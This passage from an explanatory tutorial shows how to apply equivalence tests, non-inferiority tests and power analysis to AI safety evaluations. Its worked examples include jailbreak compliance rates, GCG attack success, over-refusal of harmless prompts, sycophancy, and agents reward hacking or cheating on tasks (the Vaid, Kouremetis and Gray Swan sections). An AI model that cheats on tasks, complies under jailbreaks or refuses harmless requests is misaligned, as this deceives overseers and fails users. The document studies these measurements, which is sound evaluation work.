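- To reject a true rise of m or more, d must lie at least 1.645 standard errors above −m.

If the data pass both tests, the difference is equivalent to zero within the margin. The data pass both exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% error rate.

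*Multiple testing* (2026) explains why TOST needs no correction, even though running two tests usually calls for one. The true difference cannot be both a fall of at least m and a rise of at least m, so at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%. By the same logic, a researcher needs no correction to claim that several comparisons are all equivalent, since every one of them has to pass. Claiming equivalence only for those that passed does need a correction, because each additional comparison is another chance of a false pass.

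The method became established in drug testing, where companies have to show that two versions of a medicine deliver the same amount of drug to the bloodstream. In 1987, Schuirmann compared it with the argument that has the 20% error rate, which he called the power approach. This approach accepts equivalence when a difference is non-significant and the study had enough power.

With 176 refusals against 180, the 90% interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a fall of 7.1 points to a rise of 3.1. This is enough to establish that the models are equivalent within 10 points, but not within 5. With 169 refusals, the interval extends to a fall of 11 points, so the result doesn't establish equivalence even within 10 points.

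A developer deciding on a release may not mind if the successor refuses more harmful requests than before. A non-inferiority test uses only the first of the two tests, which checks whether safety has worsened by more than the margin. With 176 refusals, the successor is non-inferior for any margin above 7.1 points. A successor that refuses far more often would also pass, so over-refusal needs a separate test on harmless prompts.

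Equivalence tests are also useful when a study is very large. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials. At that size, an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant. The study therefore bounds how far performance could be from guessing, instead of testing whether it differs from guessing at all.

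### How many prompts it takes

Suppose both models truly refuse 90% of harmful prompts, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 3-point margin. The margin must then equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors of the difference. Solving for the number of prompts per arm gives

n = 2.49² × 2pq/m² = 6.18 × 0.18/0.03² ≈ 1,240

Equivalence takes more prompts because the data have to pass on both sides. To keep the total chance of failure at 20%, each side can fail only 10% of the time, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282:

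n = 2.93² × 2pq/m² = 8.56 × 0.18/0.03² ≈ 1,710

These sample sizes are large mostly because the margin is small. An ordinary two-sided test also needs about 1,770 prompts per arm to detect a 3-point fall from 90%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

| Margin | Baseline 98% | Baseline 90% | Baseline 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,420 | 11,130 | 25,970 |
| 2 points | 610 | 2,780 | 6,490 |
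| 3 points | 270 | 1,240 | 2,890 |

The table gives the number of prompts each arm needs for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test needs about 39% more. The figures for a 98% refusal rate with the wider margins are rough, because those tests would produce only a few harmful answers.

A small equivalence test may be impossible to pass. If both models refuse 90% of prompts and the margin is 3 points, a test with fewer than about 540 prompts per arm has a 90% interval that extends more than 3 points either way, so it fails even if the two refusal counts are identical. The opening example has only 100 prompts per arm.

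All of this assumes no true difference. If the successor is actually 1 point worse, it is only 2 points from the margin, and showing non-inferiority takes about 2,900 prompts per arm. If it is 1 point better, about 660 are enough. A developer who expects a small loss of safety should therefore choose a sample size that allows for it. Otherwise, a model within the margin will probably fail the test.

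Using the same prompts for both models also reduces the number needed here. If the two models' results differ on 9% of prompts, as the rough rule from an earlier section suggests, about 620 shared prompts are enough for non-inferiority and about 860 for equivalence.

### Where the margin comes from

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much additional harm is tolerable, which statistics cannot settle. Converting the margin into a number of harmful answers can make that judgement more concrete. If a product receives 10,000 requests a week like those in the test, a 3-point margin allows up to 300 additional harmful answers a week. A developer who would not defend that number in public should choose a smaller margin.

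In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gives two reasons for a margin of 2 points. It is the smallest difference he thinks could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and it is smaller than the spread between models on any benchmark in the study. The first is the right kind of reason, though it is still an opinion about what deployers would do. The second is weaker because two unsafe models can differ by a lot.

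A margin in percentage points also means different things at different baselines, as Gringras acknowledges. A 2-point fall in the refusal rate doubles harmful compliance if the rate starts at 98%, but raises it by only about 7% if it starts at 70%. Yet the table above shows that meeting the 2-point margin takes a sample less than a tenth as large at 98% as at 70%, so a fixed margin is easiest to meet where it allows the largest relative increase in harmful compliance.

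*SafeStart* uses an equivalence margin of 3 points, which is small relative to some baseline rates and large relative to others. Under a jailbreak prompt that tells the model not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE answers 46.6% of harmful requests, so 3 more points would be a modest increase. Without a jailbreak, Qwen3-30B, another model in the study, answers only 1.3% of the same requests. A 3-point rise would more than triple that rate and still count as equivalent.

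A developer can avoid this by setting the margin as a relative increase in harmful answers. If the margin allows a 25% increase, it is half a percentage point at a baseline of 98%, and a non-inferiority test needs about 9,700 prompts per arm. At a baseline of 70%, the margin is 7.5 points and the test needs about 460 per arm. The first number is so large because it is hard to show that a rare harm has not become noticeably more common.

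The margin also has to be smaller than the effect the test is meant to exclude. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models need to hand work to tools, used a 5-point margin to argue against an explanation based on the models' preferences, but its threshold for a preference effect was also 5 points. The paper acknowledges the overlap and relies more on another result, a difference of only 0.9 points. Its equivalence test also compared averages from three runs, which the paper notes elsewhere differ only because of server randomness. Such a test can show that the result is stable on the same questions, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

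#### Why the margin must come before the data

Someone who has already seen the results can always choose a margin wide enough to contain the confidence interval. A developer who sees 176 refusals could choose a margin of 7.5 percentage points, declare the successor non-inferior, and invent a reason for the margin afterwards. The 5% error rate would no longer apply, because the test could not have failed. Researchers can prevent this by publicly registering the margin before they collect data.

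Reporting several margins is reasonable if one of them is clearly the main one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) specified a margin of 5 points in advance for comparing eight models in pairs, then added a strict margin of 3 points and a lenient one of 7. Gringras uses a main margin of 2 points and adds margins of 1, 3 and 5. Readers who would tolerate more or less harm can then look up the margin closest to their own.

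Even if nobody set a margin beforehand, the exclusion bound is worth reporting. Zhang and Yang do this for their null results. Because their margins come from the data, they call them "exclusion bounds" and do not claim equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* likewise reports the tightest margin that its data support. In the example with 176 refusals, the developer could report that the data exclude a fall of more than 7.1 points with 95% one-sided confidence. This bound does not depend on a chosen margin, so readers can decide for themselves whether a fall of 7.1 points is acceptable.

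The two-sided interval in the first table gave a bound of 8.1 points because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5%. A report should name the confidence level, since that choice changes the bound by a full point here. When a test of a single rate finds no harmful answers, the zero-event bound from an earlier section gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out.

#### What a narrow bound still allows

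Small losses can add up over successive models. If each of five models is 2 points worse than the one before, each could pass a 3-point non-inferiority test against its predecessor while the refusal rate falls by 10 points overall. Zhang and Yang similarly warn that their bounds do not limit the slow build-up of small effects over many generations of a pipeline. Comparing every new model with a fixed reference model as well as with its predecessor would reveal the overall decline.

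A bound applies only to the outcome that the researchers measured. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) tested whether a machine-learning conference holds authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard. Such authors' borderline papers had lower acceptance rates at equal reviewer scores, but the papers' later success gave no sign of a higher standard. For citations, the data excluded a disparity above about 0.06 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues still write that the null result "is not an exoneration", because decision-makers could be using institutional prestige as a guide to quality in a way that this test may not detect. Likewise, a tight bound on refusals of single requests does not show what a model does over a long conversation.

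### A 2-point margin across four benchmarks

Gringras tested whether safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold, software that adds steps around the model. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason and call simple tools in a loop. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's draft. The map-reduce scaffold splits a task into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. Gringras registered the 2-point margin in advance, ran six models on four benchmarks and analysed 60,112 responses.

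Averaged over models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, with 90% intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, respectively. Both effects were statistically significant and also equivalent to zero within a margin of 2 points, which is possible because an effect can be real but too small to matter. The significance of the ReAct effect was fragile, since leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the effect to 0.5 points and made it non-significant.

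The results for single benchmarks are less reassuring. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7), equivalent | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
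| Truthfulness | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3), equivalent | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| Refusal | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3), equivalent | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons are equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is small because gains on truthfulness and sycophancy partly offset a large loss on social bias. Opposite effects on different models also cancel. The scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's overall score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8, so a company that uses GPT-5.2 cannot rely on the average.

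The eight failures on the equivalence test have different causes. The multi-agent scaffold failed on truthfulness because it improved the score by more than 2 points. Map-reduce failed on sycophancy because the upper end of its interval, a gain of 2.07 points, was just outside the margin. Eight of the 12 comparisons pass a non-inferiority test, which only requires ruling out a loss of more than 2 points. In the other four, the whole interval lies beyond a 2-point loss, so the data show a deterioration larger than the margin. ReAct's loss of 5.2 points on the refusal benchmark could reflect more refusals of harmless requests instead of more help with harmful ones, because three-quarters of the benchmark's prompts are harmless.

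Showing equivalence within 2 points required pooling the models. Gringras planned for an MDE of about 5.8 points for one model on one benchmark, assuming 500 prompts and a 90% baseline. If 9% of 500 shared prompts change outcome, the 90% interval extends 2.2 points either way, so even an observed difference of zero could not have shown equivalence within 2 points for that model. The pooled intervals are narrow enough, but they support a claim only about the average of these six models.

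### Paired intervals and a held-out test

*SafeStart* studies models that send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts is faster, but under the jailbreak it raised harmful compliance by 6.6 to 18.4 points in three models. The paper's remedy is to run the usual number of experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens of its answer, then fewer after that.

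The paper checks whether this restores the original behaviour to within 3 points. Each version of a model answers the same prompts, so the study uses McNemar's test for differences and 90% Tango intervals for equivalence. The Tango interval is the counterpart, for paired differences, of the Wilson interval for a single rate. The choice of interval matters particularly for equivalence tests, because if two models respond identically to 100 shared prompts, the ordinary paired interval has zero width and would prove equivalence within any margin. The 90% Tango interval extends 2.6 points either side of zero.

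With the remedy, harmful compliance across the three models was 0.4 points above the original level according to one automated judge (interval −0.6 to 1.6) and 1.5 points above it according to another (0.2 to 2.8). Both intervals lie within the margin, so the evidence supports a restoration to within 3 points. It does not support a complete restoration, because the second interval excludes zero.

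A further test used 889 new requests and tested only for non-inferiority. The remedy passed if the upper end of the 90% interval for the rise in harm was below 3 points. It passed on Qwen1.5-MoE, with a rise of 0.6 points, and on OLMoE, with a rise of 0.8. It failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with a rise of 2.6, because the data could not rule out a rise of more than 3 points. They do not show that harm rose by that much.

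In another comparison in the paper, the researchers combined the remedy with a different method of skipping experts. OLMoE's harmful compliance rose from 14.96% to 16.07%, or five more harmful answers among 448 requests. Although the rise was only 1.1 points, the result did not meet the 3-point criterion because the test was so small that the interval was too wide.

The researchers say they set the 3-point margin after the first two models had run, which weakens the equivalence claims for the main set of prompts. The held-out test is stronger evidence because they fixed its analysis, including the margin, before generating any responses to the new requests.

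### Errors that help a model pass

Careless research usually makes differences harder to detect. This hurts a researcher who hopes to find a difference with an ordinary test, but it can help one who is using an equivalence test to show that any difference is small.

Judge errors are the clearest example. The judge described earlier shrinks every difference to 85% of its true size, so a true fall of 3.5 points appears as about 3 points. To exclude a true fall of 3 points with that judge, a developer should test against a margin of about 2.55 measured points. A less accurate judge shrinks the difference more, so with enough prompts, a test that doesn't correct for this becomes easier to pass.

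Treating dependent answers as independent makes the interval too narrow, which also helps a model pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids this by using the same clustered bootstrap for its bounds as for its other intervals.

The result can also depend heavily on how a study counts unreadable answers. For Gemini 3 Pro on the multiple-choice benchmarks, Gringras finds that ReAct lowered the safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the analysis excludes them. These estimates differ by 2.2 points, which is more than the study's entire margin. Researchers therefore need to set the rule for unreadable answers in advance, along with the margin.

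### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For a null result, it is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as they are if there is one. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore support the null hypothesis.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) use both methods. They test whether details of the prompts affect scores on a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They require an equivalence test or a Bayes factor for every claim of no effect.

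Only one result met their standard for a confirmed null. Moving an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the question changed Qwen3-4B's rate of following the user by 0.7 points. The difference was equivalent to zero within a preset margin of 4.5 points (p = 0.0415), and the Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the equivalence test had only about a one-in-three chance of passing even if the true effect was exactly zero.

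In another comparison from the same study, the two methods gave different impressions. The effective sample was 28 items and the estimate was 4.3 points. The Bayes factor was 3.95, which Gupta and colleagues label as favouring the null, but the bound on the effect was 9 points. The data therefore fit "no effect" better than the alternative the researchers specified, but were still compatible with an effect that could matter.

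The main weakness of a Bayes factor is that it depends on an assumption about how large an effect is likely to be, which is set by the alternative hypothesis. In the earlier example of 180 refusals against 176, suppose the alternative is a normal distribution of differences centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then about 1.6, which is hardly any evidence. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same counts give a Bayes factor of about 5.3, because the wider alternative puts more probability on large differences that did not occur. A safety report that uses a Bayes factor should therefore state the alternative and give the interval beside it.

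## Have published safety comparisons been large enough?

Most widely used public sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to about 500 prompts. A test of that size can detect a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two refusal rates, but several of the comparisons described so far depend on differences of 5 points or less.

### What the common prompt sets can detect

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that noise at every stage, starting with the size of the prompt sets, makes safety evaluations of language models unreliable. The table takes the set sizes from their list and adds the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for each, in percentage points, for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

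| Prompt set | Prompts | Fall from 90%, separate prompts | Change from 50%, separate prompts | Shared prompts, 10% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, harmful or harmless | 100 each | 15.0 | 19.3 | 8.9 |
| XSTest, harmful | 200 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| XSTest, harmless | 250 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
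| CoCoNot, harmless | 1,306 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| CoCoNot, harmful | 3,528 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

For the harmless sets, the rate is the share of prompts that the model answers. The 50% column is relevant to jailbreaks, which often succeed on a middling share of prompts. The last column is the best guide when both models are tested on the same set.

Pooling several prompt sets helps less than their sizes suggest. JailbreakBench overlaps with AdvBench, and Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of prompts. CoCoNot is much larger than the others, but some of its harmful prompts are requests that not every developer forbids.

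Researchers also often test on only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and note that many papers barely explain how they chose the prompts. At a baseline of 90%, the smallest detectable drop is 26 percentage points with 40 separate prompts per model and 11 percentage points with 159.

When safety comparisons use few prompts, the usual reason is the compute required. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt at its default settings. This reason doesn't apply to over-refusal tests, which need only one answer to each harmless prompt.

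Researchers still use the older sets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) name HarmBench as a public benchmark for jailbreaks in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents that do alignment research. Beyer and colleagues used HarmBench's first 100 prompts for some of their experiments.

### o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In a 2024 paper, OpenAI researchers claimed that reasoning models such as o1 complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the paper's results on public prompt sets were enough to support this claim for o1 compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated the counts by measuring a published graph. Both models are now old, but the case shows how a claim can depend on the size of the test and on the judge.

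| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 safe | 247 of 313 safe | 8.6 (2.8 to 14.4) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% safe | 90% safe | 2.0 (−2.5 to 6.5) | 0.38 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 232 of 250 answered | 222 of 250 answered | 4.0 (−1.1 to 9.1) | 0.12 |

The XSTest data are compatible with o1 answering anywhere from 1 percentage point fewer to about 9 points more of the harmless prompts than Claude. A new test would need about 820 harmless prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap between the two models' answer rates. XSTest has 250, but the harmless part of CoCoNot would be large enough.

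Beyer and colleagues correctly conclude that the two public sets alone cannot establish that o1 is better than Claude on both measures. The data come close to supporting a weaker claim, that o1 is safer and not noticeably more prone to over-refusal, if we accept the automated judge's verdicts. On XSTest, the one-sided 95% bound puts the share of harmless prompts o1 answers at most about a quarter of a percentage point below Claude's.

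Their tests also don't account for both models answering the same 250 harmless prompts. With McNemar's test, which does, the gap of ten would be significant if the models differed on 20 prompts or fewer, but not if they differed on 22. The expected number is about 21 by Wang's rule of thumb, so using the per-prompt results could have changed the conclusion about XSTest.

The judge matters more than either of these points. The OpenAI paper's appendix includes human labels for StrongREJECT, which shrink the gap between Claude and o1 from 8.6 points to 2. The automated judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5. The human labels are still consistent with a gap of up to 6.5 points.

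Beyer and colleagues stress that the OpenAI paper's overall findings remain "sound and well-supported", but only because the paper also reports tests on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers cannot rerun those tests.

### False alarms and missed differences

Small test sets routinely produce errors like the apparent 10-point fall in refusals that Xu and colleagues traced to an underpowered probe. Suppose an unchanged model refuses 90% of harmful prompts, and a tester measures it twice with fresh prompts each time. With ten prompts per run, the second run shows a fall of 10 points or more 34% of the time, because one fewer refusal is a 10-point fall. The chance drops to about 7% with 50 prompts per run and about 1% with 100.

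None of these one-prompt drops would be statistically significant. The false alarm comes from reading the percentages without a significance test or confidence interval, an easy mistake when a refusal probe is a quick extra check in a paper about something else.

Xu and colleagues nearly made the opposite error on their main question, which was whether self-training teaches a model to solve new maths problems or makes it fail ones it could already solve. A pilot with 112 problems would have led them to conclude that two training methods did not differ. Counting gained and lost problems had about a tenth of the power of comparing average accuracy, so the pilot was far too small for their question, though large enough to compare accuracy.

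Results also varied by chance between training runs. For one method, the number of problems lost for each problem gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across runs that differed only in their random seed. One run would suggest that the method does more good than harm, and another the reverse. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation, so a claim that a *training method* weakens refusals needs evidence from several trained models. One model is enough if the claim is only about that model, such as a developer's successor model.

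### Why significant results from small tests are too large

In a small test, only a large observed difference can reach statistical significance. If the true difference is modest, results are significant only when chance makes the difference look bigger.

In the developer's comparison, with true refusal rates of 90% and 84% and 100 separate prompts per model, the threshold for significance is a fall of 9.3 points. With a standard error of 4.74 points, that is 0.70 standard errors above the true fall of 6. If we call this distance a, the average of the significant results is

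average significant fall = true fall + standard error × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a and 1 − Φ(a) is the area above a. Here the height is 0.312 and the area is 0.242, so the ratio is 1.29 and the average is 6 + 4.74 × 1.29, or 12.1 points. The significant results exaggerate the fall by a factor of two.

| Prompts per arm | Power against a 6-point fall | Average fall among significant results |
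|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 16.6 points |
| 100 | 24% | 12.1 points |
| 200 | 43% | 9.1 points |
| 492 | 80% | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 98% | 6.1 points |

The exaggeration nearly disappears when power is high, because most results then reach significance and little selection remains. It only requires that researchers report, or readers remember, significant results more often than others, so it can occur without misconduct or a faulty test.

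An exaggerated estimate can also leave the next study underpowered. A researcher who reads that refusals fell by 12.1 points and plans a replication to detect that difference will use about 143 prompts per arm. Because the true fall is 6 points, the replication has 33% power. It will probably not find a significant difference, and readers may conclude that the original finding was false when only its size was wrong.

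### When a small test is enough

Researchers can reasonably reply that many effects in AI safety are large, and that detecting a large effect doesn't take many prompts. Beyer and colleagues accept that noisy results from small samples can still serve as a proof of concept. In one of their own experiments, GCG attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 77% of 100 HarmBench prompts with the recommended system prompt and on 47% without it. If the two runs are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is 17 to 43 points. Even a 17-point difference would be important, so 100 prompts were enough.

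The same experiments include differences that 100 prompts are too few to settle. A different chat template, the text that marks where each speaker's turn begins, raised the success rate from 77% to 85%. If the two runs had used separate prompts, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −3 to 19 percentage points. Because they used the same prompts, the difference could still be significant, but only if no more than 12 of the 100 prompts changed outcome.

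Beyer and colleagues also report a 14-point drop for a model stored at lower numerical precision, but the runs they compare used different chat templates. With the same template, the drop is from 77% to 71%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce between separate runs of this size.

Some recent studies are far larger than their main effects require. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Fewer than 20 independent agents per group would be enough to detect that gap. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Detecting that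 gap takes about 26 agents per group. However, agents in a network influence each other, so the number of separate networks matters as well as the number of agents.

A study can also be large enough for its overall result but too small for its more detailed results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Across all the models, the cheating rate fell sharply, from 33.0% under the baseline prompt to 8.5% under the strictest warning.

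The study also reports that four models cheated more when told not to, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt. In a paired test, one model's increase can't be significant unless at least six tasks change from honest to cheating, which is 26 percentage points. With 22 models, a few small increases would be unsurprising even if the warning made no model worse.

Researchers can't rely on an effect being large, because nobody knows its size before the test. A large difference in a small test may reflect a large effect or exaggerate a small one. The low end of the interval is a better guide than the estimate, provided the result wasn't picked out from many others. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers run the full set for their main claims.

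### Claims of no loss

A developer who wants to show that nothing changed cannot rely on effects being large. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. The claims came from research papers, developers' descriptions of their models, and documentation for software that runs the models. Of the 16 claims that met the audit's criteria, none set a numerical margin in advance or released the item-by-item results that would let a reader rerun the comparison. Five gave too little information to assess at all.

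The audit classified the other 11 by comparing each evaluation's size with the number of items needed to show equivalence within 2 points. It assessed only the strength of the evidence, so it did not judge any claim to be false.

For a share ψ of items on which the two models differ and a margin m, the audit's rule is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × ψ/m² = 6.18 × ψ/m²

At the median disagreement in its data, 12%, this comes to 1,855 items. But 0.842 is the multiplier for a non-inferiority test. With this many items, an equivalence test has only 60% power, even if the models are equal. The correct multiplier for an equivalence test, 1.282, raises the requirement to about 2,570 items. The published rule is therefore too lenient, and evaluations too small to meet it are even further from the size they need.

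The number of items required depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. Under the audit's rule, GPQA, a very difficult science test, needs 749 items, while MMLU, a broader knowledge test, needs 2,164 because compression changes more answers on it. Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the original and compressed models had identical accuracy, the models still differed on individual items.

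The 11 benchmark families in the audit's sample-size table measure abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, not refusal, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. If two models differ on 9% of shared harmful prompts, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs about 1,930 prompts. Of the harmful sets in the first table, only CoCoNot is that large. At the same rate of disagreement, StrongREJECT could show equivalence within about 5 points and JailbreakBench within about 9.

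In the audit's own experiment, the compressed models themselves varied by chance. The experiment compared two compression methods, each of which uses a small sample of text to adjust the model. Changing that sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Safety test results for one compressed copy may therefore not apply to another made by the same method.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

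In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system or breaks a rule instead of doing its task properly. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch.

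Fable's rate is about five times Astra's. By the two-proportion formula, detecting a difference between true rates of 0.8% and 4.1% with 80% power requires about 340 independent runs per model. An exact test would need somewhat more, because 340 runs per model would produce only about three cheating runs for one model and 14 for the other.

Faisal writes that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but doesn't give the total number of runs per model. Some scenarios must have had more than one variant. With one variant each, there would be 125 runs per model and 0.8% would be a single cheating run, but every rate would then be a multiple of 0.8%, and 4.1% is not.

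The reported uncertainty gives a better estimate of the effective sample size. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one calculated from 140 independent runs.

With 140 runs per model, the two rates correspond to about one cheating run for Astra and six for Fable. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12 for those counts. If the true rates were 0.8% and 4.1%, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Astra's 0.8% lies below the interval for a model at 4.1%, but that doesn't make the difference significant, because Astra's rate also has sampling error.

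The number of runs needed varies enormously across the ranking:

| Comparison | Cheating rates | Independent runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | about 16,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | about 590 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | about 340 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | about 130 |
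| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8% and 62.8% | about 10 |

The tracker gives strong evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra, but little evidence about the order of the models at the top.

Runs of the same scenario are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that finds a shortcut once will probably find it again. If five runs of a variant have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 340 independent runs become about 1,030 actual ones. (If Gray Swan's interval already allows for this, 140 is the effective number and the actual number is higher.)

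An average over 25 scenarios can also depend heavily on one of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average rate of 4%, almost exactly Fable's. That one scenario might be unusual, so there would be little reason to expect a 4% rate elsewhere. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%, because the rate in each scenario cannot exceed 100%.

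All the models faced the same scenarios, so a paired comparison by scenario would be more informative than the averages. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and by environment (11 in total), so readers can check at least roughly whether a gap is widespread.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses an automated monitor to find cheating, and warns that its rates are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If the monitor misses more cheating by one model than by another, the measured difference between their cheating rates is wrong too.

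Gray Swan's public competitions have the opposite problem from its cheating benchmark. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that overall rate would be less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the 157,308 successful attempts came from only 1,179 people, an average of 133 each, and someone who finds an attack that works can reuse it. A confidence interval for the difference between two models should therefore be calculated by resampling people, keeping each person's attempts together.
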